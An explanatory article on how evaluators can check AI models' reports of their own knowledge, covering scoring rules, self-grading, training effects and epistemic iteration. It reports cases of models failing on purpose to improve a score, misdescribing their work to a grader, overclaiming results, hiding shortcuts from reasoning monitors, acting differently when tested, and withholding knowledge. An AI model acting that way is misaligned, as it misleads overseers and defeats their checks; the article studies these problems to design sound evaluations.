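where *L<sub>f</sub>* is the most that the actual probabilities can move for a given change in the prediction, *L<sub>G</sub>* is how steeply the expected score of an honest prediction changes with the probability, and γ is how strongly that score curves. With no influence, *L<sub>f</sub>* is 0 and so is the distance. For yes-or-no predictions with limited influence, someone can design a scoring rule that makes the distance as small as they like. For predictions with more than two possible outcomes, they can't.

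"Will I answer this correctly?" calls for a yes-or-no prediction, but the forecaster in their analysis affects the outcome only by making the prediction, whereas a tested model also writes the answer. The model can write a wrong answer whatever confidence it has stated, and a rule designed for a forecaster with little influence does not protect an evaluator against that.

Scoring accuracy separately helps. The evaluator publishes the number of right answers next to the Brier score and compares it with the number the same model gets right when nobody asks for its confidence. If asking for confidence lowers the number from 70 to 35, the evaluator should give the model no credit for a good Brier score.

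A developer who combines accuracy and the Brier score into a single score has to give accuracy enough weight that a model can't do better by failing on purpose. Suppose each right answer takes *c* off the Brier score, where lower is better. A model with a chance *q* of being right has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) − *cq* if it tries and reports that chance honestly, and 0 if it fails on purpose and predicts that it will fail. Trying is better only if *c* is greater than 1 − *q*. For the model that is right 70% of the time, *c* must be more than 0.3, but on a question where it has a 10% chance, *c* must be more than 0.9. Setting *c* to 1 makes trying the better choice whenever the model has any chance of being right.

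The evaluator can also collect the forecast and the answer in separate sessions, so that the model doesn't see its forecast when it answers. In a related theoretical result, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster ends up making honest or nearly honest predictions if it learns by fitting them to past outcomes and treats those outcomes as given. Dishonest predictions come from rewarding the forecaster for the outcomes that its predictions cause.

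Separate sessions also deal with a version of the problem that doesn't require the model to aim at a good score. A model that has just written "I probably can't solve this" may go on to make a weak attempt because that fits the text so far, and an agent might stop after the first obstacle. The forecast would then make itself come true. The same method works for confidence in an answer the model has already given. The evaluator collects the answer in one conversation and asks how likely it is to be right in another.

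### Models that write or grade the test

Many evaluations now produce more answers than people can mark, so evaluators use a language model to grade them. If they use the model they are testing, the grade may not measure what they think. Suppose a model has learned the right answers to 80 questions and wrong answers to another 20. If it answers all 100 and then grades itself, it will probably give itself full marks, because every answer agrees with what it has learned. It would also mark someone else's correct answers to those 20 questions as wrong. The grade measures how consistent the model's outputs are and depends very little on whether they are correct.

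A model can also mislead the evaluator when it writes the test questions. Suppose it knows 10 of a contract's 40 clauses. If it is asked to write 20 questions about the contract, it will tend to ask about the clauses it knows and may then answer all 20 correctly. If the evaluator instead drew clauses at random and wrote four-option questions about them, the model would get about 44% right, including lucky guesses.

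A model can also make mistakes when it designs a test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work, including running a small experiment on other models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for those models so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If an evaluator had used those results as ground truth, a model that correctly said it could answer the questions would have looked overconfident.

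In November 2026, Epoch AI published results for six newer models, none of which met its standard for employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work. We know the human work was better because people graded the work by hand. If the models had been the only graders, their preference would have looked like evidence that they had done well.

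Models can also give too favorable an account of their work. Owen and Bye (2026) subtitled their article *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". They describe a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains.

A human grader who reads the model's account first can be misled by it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes reviewing solutions that an automated grader had marked as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's descriptions of the solutions made the automated grader seem to have bugs. But the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had described, the difference mattered, and the automated grader was right. A grader should look at the work before reading the model's account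 of it, or not read the account at all.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured how much models favor their own answers. Eight models each answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked about patient care. Then each model ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told which model had written which. A model might rank its own answer first because it really is the best, so the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

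self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

The average was 1.22 places, and all eight models favored their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest.

The measured difference of 1.22 places slightly overstates how much a model favors its own answer compared with a neutral judge, because the other seven judges also move their own answers up and push the rest down. If every judge lifts its own answer by *b* places, the other seven answers in its ranking fall by an average of *b*/7, so the measured difference is *b* + *b*/7. Setting this equal to 1.22 gives a *b* of about 1.07. A model therefore raises its own answer by roughly one place in a ranking of eight, which is enough to change which answer wins when they are close.

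The preference appeared even though the names were hidden, so hiding them doesn't solve the problem. Revealing them reduced the preference slightly, by 0.094 places on average. It persisted whether or not the judges had a list of criteria. In simulated patient consultations, the preference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Models may favor their own answers without recognizing them. If a model treats length and caution as marks of a good answer, it will write long, cautious answers and also rank them highly. Wataoka and colleagues, cited by Ansari and colleagues, found that model judges give higher ratings to text that is more predictable to them, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it.

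Using a stronger model as the judge doesn't reliably help. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the same bias in every model it tested as a judge of answers about images, and that models built on Alibaba's Qwen tended to favor one another. An evaluator testing a Qwen model should therefore use a grader from another company.

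Most of this evidence is about open-ended answers, where judges can reasonably disagree. A grader that only checks whether "about a month" matches "thirty days" has less opportunity to show favoritism. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* reports that giving judges a reference answer significantly changed their self-preference in most cases.

The remedy is to write the answer key beforehand, without the tested model's help, and to use an independent grader. If the answers require judgment, the graders can be people or, as Ansari and colleagues recommend, a panel of models from different families. A person then checks a sample of the grades. A panel can't replace the key, though, because models from different companies may all have learned the same mistake.

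### Training on the reports

An independent grader can confirm that a model's reports are accurate on the test, but training may have made them accurate only on that test, or changed what the model reports without changing what it knows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related effect that Google saw by accident. In one training run, a penalty for exploiting flaws in the task to get a good score was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

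According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

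Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the shortcuts were disappearing. If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the scoring could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although both were single runs, and the one with the penalty was small and not part of any released model. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

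Google's result concerns behavior, and it doesn't show that training affects knowledge reports in the same way. But both kinds of training act on what the model writes. In Google's case, the penalty applied to what the model wrote about its shortcuts, and the writing changed much more than the shortcuts did. Now suppose a developer penalizes a model each time it says "I know" and then gets the answer wrong. The model could learn to tell better what it knows, or it could just say "I know" less often. If it went from claiming to know 500 answers and getting 50 wrong to claiming to know 100 and getting one wrong, the penalty would nearly disappear even if its self-knowledge hadn't improved.

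Penalizing forecasts that mention later events could go wrong in a similar way. The model might stop mentioning the events but still use them. In the study by Li and colleagues, models used later events without mentioning them even when there was no penalty.

The remedy is to keep the validation reports out of training. Developers can still train models to report what they know. Such training helped in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, but they could tell only because they had left half of their invented characters out of the training.

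Suppose 65% of a model's reports about its knowledge are true, and the developer trains it on the 1,000 validation questions until 95% of its reports about them are true. The model may have learned something general about its own knowledge, or only which of those questions to answer with "I know". The developer can find out which by testing it on new questions. If 95% of its reports on the new questions are true, the improvement is real, and if 65% are, the training taught the model nothing beyond the original questions. The new questions should come from different documents, because the model could otherwise carry over what it learned about a document from one question to the next.

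Test results can influence a model even if the developer never trains on them. Suppose the developer makes ten versions, tests each on 200 questions and releases the one with the best score. If 65% of the reports are true in every version, and the versions' scores vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 70% through luck. The developer should therefore choose a version with one set of questions and measure its accuracy with another that nobody has used before. The developer must also take this measurement after the last round of training, because Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to predict itself can change the behavior it is predicting.

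### Recognizing a test and withholding knowledge

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and act differently, or it may withhold knowledge. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some tests of their behavior.

Anthropic describes its safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in the model's system card. In one, an investigator with tools for reading hidden states checked each conversation in an automated audit for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. A judge then scored each conversation from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the signs were connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of the conversations, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier Claude models.

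*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior. Most of the 43% could be choices the model would have made anyway, or choices that made it look safer than it is. The figure also comes from audits, and may be a poor guide to tests of factual knowledge, which give a model less to react to.

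A small experiment by peralice provides some evidence about the size of the effect. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut 34% of the time. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

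If knowledge reports change in the same way, a model might claim less in a test than it does when a lawyer uses it at work, and the validation would apply only to its reports in tests. Evaluators can make this less likely by building the test from questions that people have asked, in their original wording. They can also collect reports from ordinary use, with the users' permission, and check them afterward.

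### Remedies with and without intent

Most of the problems described so far can arise without intent. A cautious model skips questions, a model that predicts failure makes a weak attempt, a grader favors answers written in its own style, and training changes a model's wording. A model acts with intent when it gives worse answers or false reports because doing so serves some goal, such as getting a better score or hiding its abilities. Evaluators usually can't tell whether a problem is intentional, so they should know which remedies depend on whether it is.

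Choosing the questions, writing the answer key from records and using an independent grader work in both cases because they don't depend on the model's cooperation. They can't ensure that the model answers as well as it can, but they prevent it from influencing what counts as a right answer. Keeping validation reports out of training also helps because it removes a reward for reports that merely look accurate, whether the model would have learned to produce them as a habit or as a means to an end.

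Requiring an answer to every question works only if the model tries to answer correctly. In the example with 1,000 questions, a model that denied knowing 500 of the answers out of caution would get 300 of them right when made to answer, which would reveal its false denials. A model that was withholding its knowledge could answer at chance, getting about 125 right if each question had four options, and its denials would look true.

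Asking for the forecast and the answer in separate sessions stops the forecast from affecting the answer through the text of the conversation, but a model can still fail on purpose in every session. Scoring the model's accuracy separately from its forecasts reveals the lost accuracy only if the evaluator has another estimate of what the model can do, for instance from its work for ordinary users.

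If a model might be withholding knowledge, an evaluator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's effort. Planted knowledge can provide this evidence if the evaluator confirmed that the model had learned it before there was any reason to hide it. The Probe of Internal Recognition, which reads hidden states, can also provide it, except on models trained to evade the probe. A very low score can also be evidence of withholding. A model that is guessing has only about a 0.3% chance of getting all of 20 four-option questions wrong, so a model that does so has probably recognized the right answers and avoided them.

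## When checked reports justify trust in unchecked ones

An evaluator who picks the questions, writes the key from records and uses an independent grader can find out how accurate a model's reports were on those questions. But people who use the model will mostly ask it about other things. To get from the reports someone has checked to the ones nobody has, the evaluator needs an inference with three premises:

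1. The model's checked reports were accurate.
2. The unchecked report comes from the same process as the checked ones.
3. Nothing that affects this process differs between the two cases.

If all three hold, the unchecked report is probably accurate too.

Where random sampling is possible, it satisfies premises 2 and 3. If the evaluator draws the checked reports at random from all the reports that users receive, whatever process produces the unchecked reports will also produce a similar share of the checked ones. But the sample can't include reports on questions that have no answer key, where reports are most useful.

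Suppose a chatbot correctly says that it knows 50 famous court rulings and doesn't know 50 private contracts. Its reports might depend on what it learned, or it might just be repeating that chatbots know famous texts and not private ones. Both processes would give the same reports, but only the first would stay accurate if a law firm trained the chatbot on the firm's private contracts.

An unchecked report can also come from the same process as the checked ones but be less accurate because the conditions have changed. For example, a user may insist that the model must know the answer, or the test may have rewarded caution that ordinary use doesn't.

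Checking more reports strengthens only premise 1. Say 95% of the checked reports were true, and the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the unchecked report comes from the same process under the same conditions. If a report from any other source would be true half the time, the chance that this one is true is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

If the evaluator checked a hundred times as many reports and found them all true, this would rise only to 0.90. Evidence that raised the 80% to 95% would bring it to about 0.93.

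### Training on questions with known answers

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) proposed a way to get this kind of evidence. They wanted to learn whether AI systems have conscious experiences, desires or other states that would make the systems matter morally for their own sake. Nobody knows the correct answer when a model is asked "Do you feel pain?", and Perez and Long consider current models' answers to such questions spurious because models imitate human writing and developers reward some answers over others.

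They suggest training a model on questions about itself that people can answer, such as which of two topics it knows more about or whether it can access the internet. The evaluator then tests the model on categories of questions left out of training, preferably very different ones. In their example, the training covers concepts like uncertainty and task performance, and the test covers concepts like what influenced an answer. If the model can apply those new concepts to itself correctly, there is some reason to hope it can do the same with "desire".

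They also propose a control in which a second copy of the model gets similar training without the self-reference, so that "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" becomes "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" If the two copies differ in how readily they claim to have desires, the difference comes from what the first copy learned about itself.

Perez and Long add several further checks:

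- The model should give consistent answers when the evaluator rewords a question.
- Variants of the model that differ only in something trivial, such as the order of the training examples, should give similar reports.
- The reports should be resilient, which means that evidence from outside doesn't easily change them. Resilience is different from confidence. Someone may be only 17% sure that a fair die will land on one, but hardly any argument will move them from 17%.
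- Researchers should look inside the model for a state that plausibly corresponds to the report and helps to cause it.

The proposal suits knowledge reports better than reports about moral status, because the last step requires much less extrapolation. Reports about chemistry are closer to reports about law than reports about uncertainty are to reports about desire, and an evaluator can check at least some of the reports about law.

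The further checks are less helpful for knowledge reports. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' descriptions of themselves can be very stable yet fit other models equally well. Variants trained on the same text could all repeat the same outdated cutoff date. A resilient report may come from a firmly held false belief. So these checks can expose a bad report, but a report that passes them may still be wrong. Perez and Long call their proposal preliminary and say they are not confident it will work.

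### What trained confidence follows

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested how far this kind of training carries over when the reports are about knowledge. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered medicine, a range of academic subjects, and arithmetic. They left whole categories out of training and tested the models on those.

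Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the left-out categories was 0.73. But the confidence was then a number that a probe read from the hidden states, so the improvement doesn't show that the models got better at saying how sure they were.

Yax and colleagues then compared this trained confidence with two properties of the model's answers. One was its accuracy, meaning the probability it gave to the right option. The other was its output consistency, which they measured as

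consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*,

where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. Consistency is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

The table gives the correlations for one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B.

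| Left-out questions | Confidence and accuracy | Confidence and consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine (eyes, skin and physiology) | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic (easy multiplication) | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, confidence mostly followed how consistently the model chose the same answer. It was far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose the same wrong one. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, although the model's actual accuracy on many questions was much lower. On arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly.

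The likely reason is that the arithmetic test was close to the training. The models had trained on easy addition and subtraction and on harder multiplication, so easy multiplication was hardly new to them. Ophthalmology is much further from the other medical topics. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and academic subjects, confidence again tracked consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy.

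The models' confidence began to follow consistency early in training. It began to follow accuracy later and, outside arithmetic, only on the training questions, where it ended up matching accuracy almost perfectly. An evaluator who checked only questions like those would find the reports accurate and think the model had excellent self-knowledge. But its reports on other subjects would depend on a different signal, so premise 2 would be false.

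Yax and colleagues suggest that a model tracks consistency by using information about its own state, which it can do for any question. It tracks accuracy by learning where it tends to succeed, much as an outside observer would, and what it learns doesn't extend to unfamiliar subjects.

Confidence that follows consistency is still useful, as the correlation of 0.81 with accuracy shows. Its usefulness depends on how often the answers the model gives consistently are right. If 95% of them are right in contract law but only 60% in tax law, such a model will report the same confidence in both. An evaluator could get much of the same information by asking each question 20 times and counting the answers.

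The models in this study were small, answered without reasoning first, and each learned from a single set of questions. Training on a much wider range of questions, as Perez and Long propose, might teach a model something more general. But a model has no separate access to the truth, so it is hard to see how it could detect a false belief that looks from the inside just like a true one.

### Small changes to a task

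A model may give different reports even on questions that look very similar. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had four models write tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that the models judged difficult but feasible for themselves. Each model wrote 34 tasks per field and confirmed its judgment when the researchers asked again.

The researchers then made three altered versions of each task. They replaced technical terms with others from the same field, translated the instructions into German, French or Spanish, changed the numbers by about 15% and reordered lists. The changes were meant to keep the tasks equally difficult, but the models often said they could no longer do them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rejected 79% of the altered tasks, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%.

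Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had memorized solutions to familiar problems and mistaken this for an ability to solve problems of that kind. If so, a model's accurate report that it can solve a textbook problem is poor evidence that its reports on slightly different problems are accurate.

The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, because the researchers inferred the memorization from the changed reports and didn't check whether the models could reproduce the original tasks or solutions from memory. They also inspected only a tenth of the altered tasks by hand. Changing terms and numbers automatically could easily make some tasks impossible, and a model would be right to reject those.

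The prompt also changed. When the models confirmed that a task was feasible, the prompt described it as "a simple task" and asked for a one-word reply. For the altered version, a model that said the task was feasible also had to solve it. Running the original tasks with the second prompt would have shown how many rejections came from the prompt alone.

The researchers also did not compare the models' reports with their success on the tasks. If a model accepts a task and rejects an equivalent one, at least one of the reports is wrong, but it could be either. GPT-5's false denials about economic facts show that a model can underrate itself as well as overrate itself. The study is therefore better evidence that reports can change when a task changes slightly than that models overrate themselves.

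### Looking for a shared process inside the model

An evaluator who could see how a model produces its reports wouldn't have to guess from the questions whether two reports come from the same process. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for an internal sign that a model's reports draw on the same source as its behavior. They used planted preferences for invented characters, as in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues.

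They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on choices alone and compared two checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training). The table gives the correlations.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choices match the planted preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reports match the choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Atkinson and colleagues call the match between reports and choices "faithfulness". It rose sharply even though the model had no training on reports. Because the two checkpoints made similar choices, the choices alone would have given little reason to trust one checkpoint's reports more than the other's.

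A language model computes in a series of layers, and the later checkpoint held the preferences five or six layers sooner than the earlier checkpoint did. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this let the parts of the model that produce descriptions use the preferences. In a smaller model, limiting the training to the early layers made the reports more faithful, which fits this explanation.

The researchers then tried to tell faithful models from unfaithful ones without reading their reports. They taught 32 new characters to copies of both checkpoints, one character per copy. For each copy, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained component contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. If the model uses the same parts for both, the two sets of contributions should be similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08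 for the unfaithful ones.

The scores varied a lot within each group. If each group's scores were roughly bell-shaped, about 56% of the faithful models and 1.4% of the unfaithful ones would score above 0.3, so a score above 0.3 would favor faithfulness by about 40 to 1. A score below 0.1 would favor unfaithfulness by only about 3 to 1. Atkinson and colleagues also say that low similarity is not strong evidence against a report.

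Even the 40 to 1 figure holds only for models like these. Every faithful model came from the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one from the earlier checkpoint, so the similarity score might reflect some other difference between the two. In a fairer test, which compared different characters within one model, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.197. That accounts for about 4% of the variation, and the 95% interval (0.006 to 0.375) almost includes zero.

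The setting is also very narrow. The preferences are weighted sums of five attributes, the training changed only small components added to the model, and the reports are about preferences rather than knowledge.

This kind of evidence could still help where checking more answers can't, because it bears directly on whether the reports share a process. But it doesn't avoid the circularity. Atkinson and colleagues could validate their score only because they knew which models were faithful, and they say that no internal measure can be validated without ground truth in some setting. An evaluator who uses the score on unchecked reports again assumes that what held in the checked cases holds in the new ones.

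### Improving a thermometer without a correct one

People who built thermometers had a similar problem. To read a temperature from the height of a column of mercury, you have to know how mercury expands as it warms, and you can't measure that without a thermometer you already trust. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how scientists dealt with this. NYU's lecture notes on the book set out the main steps.

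Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°, one filled with alcohol read 44° and one filled with water read 26°. In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find the right liquid by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature should be. Mercury came closest to his calculations, but they assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, which others disputed.

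Henri Victor Regnault avoided such assumptions in the 1840s. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350°, two mercury thermometers made with different glass read 360.5° and 354°. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3° over the range he tested.

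Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer, to correct for a small amount of air in its thin tubes. This was reasonable because any error in that correction would hardly affect the result. Chang calls the general idea epistemic iteration, which the HPS Podcast explains as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it.

An evaluator can work in the same way. They can use a model's stated confidence to find questions worth checking, even if it is unreliable. If they find that the model is often sure and wrong about tax law, they can add more tax questions and stop relying on its confidence there. Invented items can serve as fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water, and so can planted knowledge once the evaluator has confirmed that the model learned it.

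Evaluators can also use Regnault's test to reject unreliable self-reports. If a model claims to know a contract when asked in English and denies it when asked in French, at least one report is wrong, and the evaluator can tell without having the contract. But passing the test means less for a model than for a thermometer. Yax and colleagues' models were most misleading when they consistently gave the same wrong answer.

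Regnault also relied on the principle that a body has only one temperature at a time. But a model can know a fact by one standard and not by another, so a multiple-choice test and an open question can give different results without either being wrong.

Unlike a thermometer, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Further training can also change how it produces its reports, so an evaluator can't assume that a method that worked on last year's model will work on this year's.

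Researchers have a similar dispute about measuring consciousness. Mckilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, thinks that epistemic iteration faces serious challenges there, partly because researchers have limited access to what they want to measure. Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, rejects two of the main arguments that calibration is impossible. Evaluators of knowledge reports are in a much better position than consciousness researchers because they can look up many of the answers.

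### Abilities that depend on self-knowledge

Philosophers have the same worry about introspection, since nobody else can look at your hunger and compare it with what you say. *Calibrating Introspection* (Spener, 2015) answers that we can check introspection by whether people succeed at things that depend on it. To focus binoculars, a birdwatcher judges whether things look fuzzy and turns the wheel until they look sharp. If those judgments were usually wrong, birdwatchers couldn't focus binoculars this way.

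Spener argues that it is rational to treat introspective judgments as knowledge when doing so helps explain an ability that depends on them. One of her examples is ordering the right amount of pizza by judging how hungry you are. People get feedback when they succeed or fail, which is one reason their confidence in such judgments can be reasonable.

For a model, the equivalent would be a task that it can do well only if it can tell what it knows. Suppose an agent has 1,000 questions, can answer 600 from memory and may look up 400. If it looks up the 400 it doesn't know, it gets all 1,000 right. If it chooses at random, it gets about 760, because it can answer only about 60% of the remaining 600. A score of 900 would show that its choices carry information about what it knows or about what tends to be hard. Ackerman's Delegate Game uses this principle and controls for difficulty.

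Such a task doesn't depend on how the model talks about itself, which is useful in general but a weakness if the evaluator wants to validate what the model says. An agent could be good at deciding when to search and bad at saying what it knows. Similarly, the signal that Ferrando and colleagues found affected refusals much more than claims to know. To apply Spener's argument to reports, the evaluator should make the agent's actions depend on them, for example by letting it search only after it has said "I don't know".

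People can also learn from repeatedly ordering too much pizza, but a deployed model usually keeps the same parameters however often it is wrong. Its confidence therefore doesn't become more trustworthy through use unless someone collects the errors and acts on them.

Spener's argument also limits how much precision to trust. Being able to order a suitable pizza supports judgments like "very hungry" or "not very hungry", but nothing finer. Likewise, an agent that searches at the right times supports its reports that it does or doesn't know something, but not a claim to be 87% sure. The successful actions and the reports must also concern the same subject. Knowing that you have a headache doesn't help you focus binoculars, so focusing them well doesn't support your reports of headaches. Similarly, an agent's success with law questions is little evidence that its reports on medicine are accurate.

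### Leaving out whole categories

The evaluator can test how far accuracy carries over to new kinds of question. They leave whole categories of question out of any training or adjustment of the model's reports, then measure accuracy on those categories, from the most to the least similar to the ones they included. They trust unchecked reports only within the range of similarity where the reports stayed accurate.

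In an imaginary example, a developer has trained a chatbot's stated confidence on questions about employment contracts. The evaluator collects 200 new answers in each of four categories, and the chatbot's stated confidence averages 90% in every category. The last column covers only the questions that the chatbot gets wrong every time the evaluator asks.

| Category | Right answers | 95% interval | Confidence when always wrong |
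| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment contracts | 89% | 85–93% | 40% |
| Other contracts | 86% | 81–91% | 60% |
| Property law | 71% | 65–77% | 88% |
| Tax law | 58% | 51–65% | 90% |

The evaluator could accept the chatbot's average confidence for contracts in general but not for property or tax law. The last column shows that on other contracts, where the average is still about right, the chatbot is already worse at flagging its persistent mistakes. This matters more than the average to a lawyer who relies on single answers.

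The categories left out of training have to be about as far from the training questions as the questions people will ask. Yax and colleagues left out a whole category of arithmetic, and the result looked excellent because the training had covered similar problems. They measured distance with a program that turns each question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for questions with similar meanings, and averaged the distance to the 100 nearest training questions. An evaluator could measure distance the same way and withhold trust from reports on any question farther from the training questions than the tested ones.

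Differences other than meaning between checked and unchecked questions also matter. Kale and Nadadur's altered tasks had nearly the same content as the originals but different terms, numbers and languages. The evaluator should therefore also vary the language, the length of the conversation, the date of the facts and how strongly the user presses for an answer. Otherwise an unchecked question may count as close to a checked one even though something else that affects the report has changed.

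The number of categories tested matters as well as the number of questions in each. Suppose the evaluator picks eight categories at random from those that users ask about, and the reports are accurate in all eight. The calculation used for error-free case checks then gives a 95% upper bound of about 31% on the share of categories with inaccurate reports. Asking 10,000 questions in each category instead of 200 wouldn't lower this bound, but testing more categories would.

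Some questions, such as whether a model could solve an open problem, have no answer key yet. The evaluator can record the model's reports now and check them when the answers are known, as Khaitan and colleagues did with conjectures. Until then, these questions differ from the checked ones by more than the evaluator has tested, so a good record on contracts gives little reason to trust the reports.
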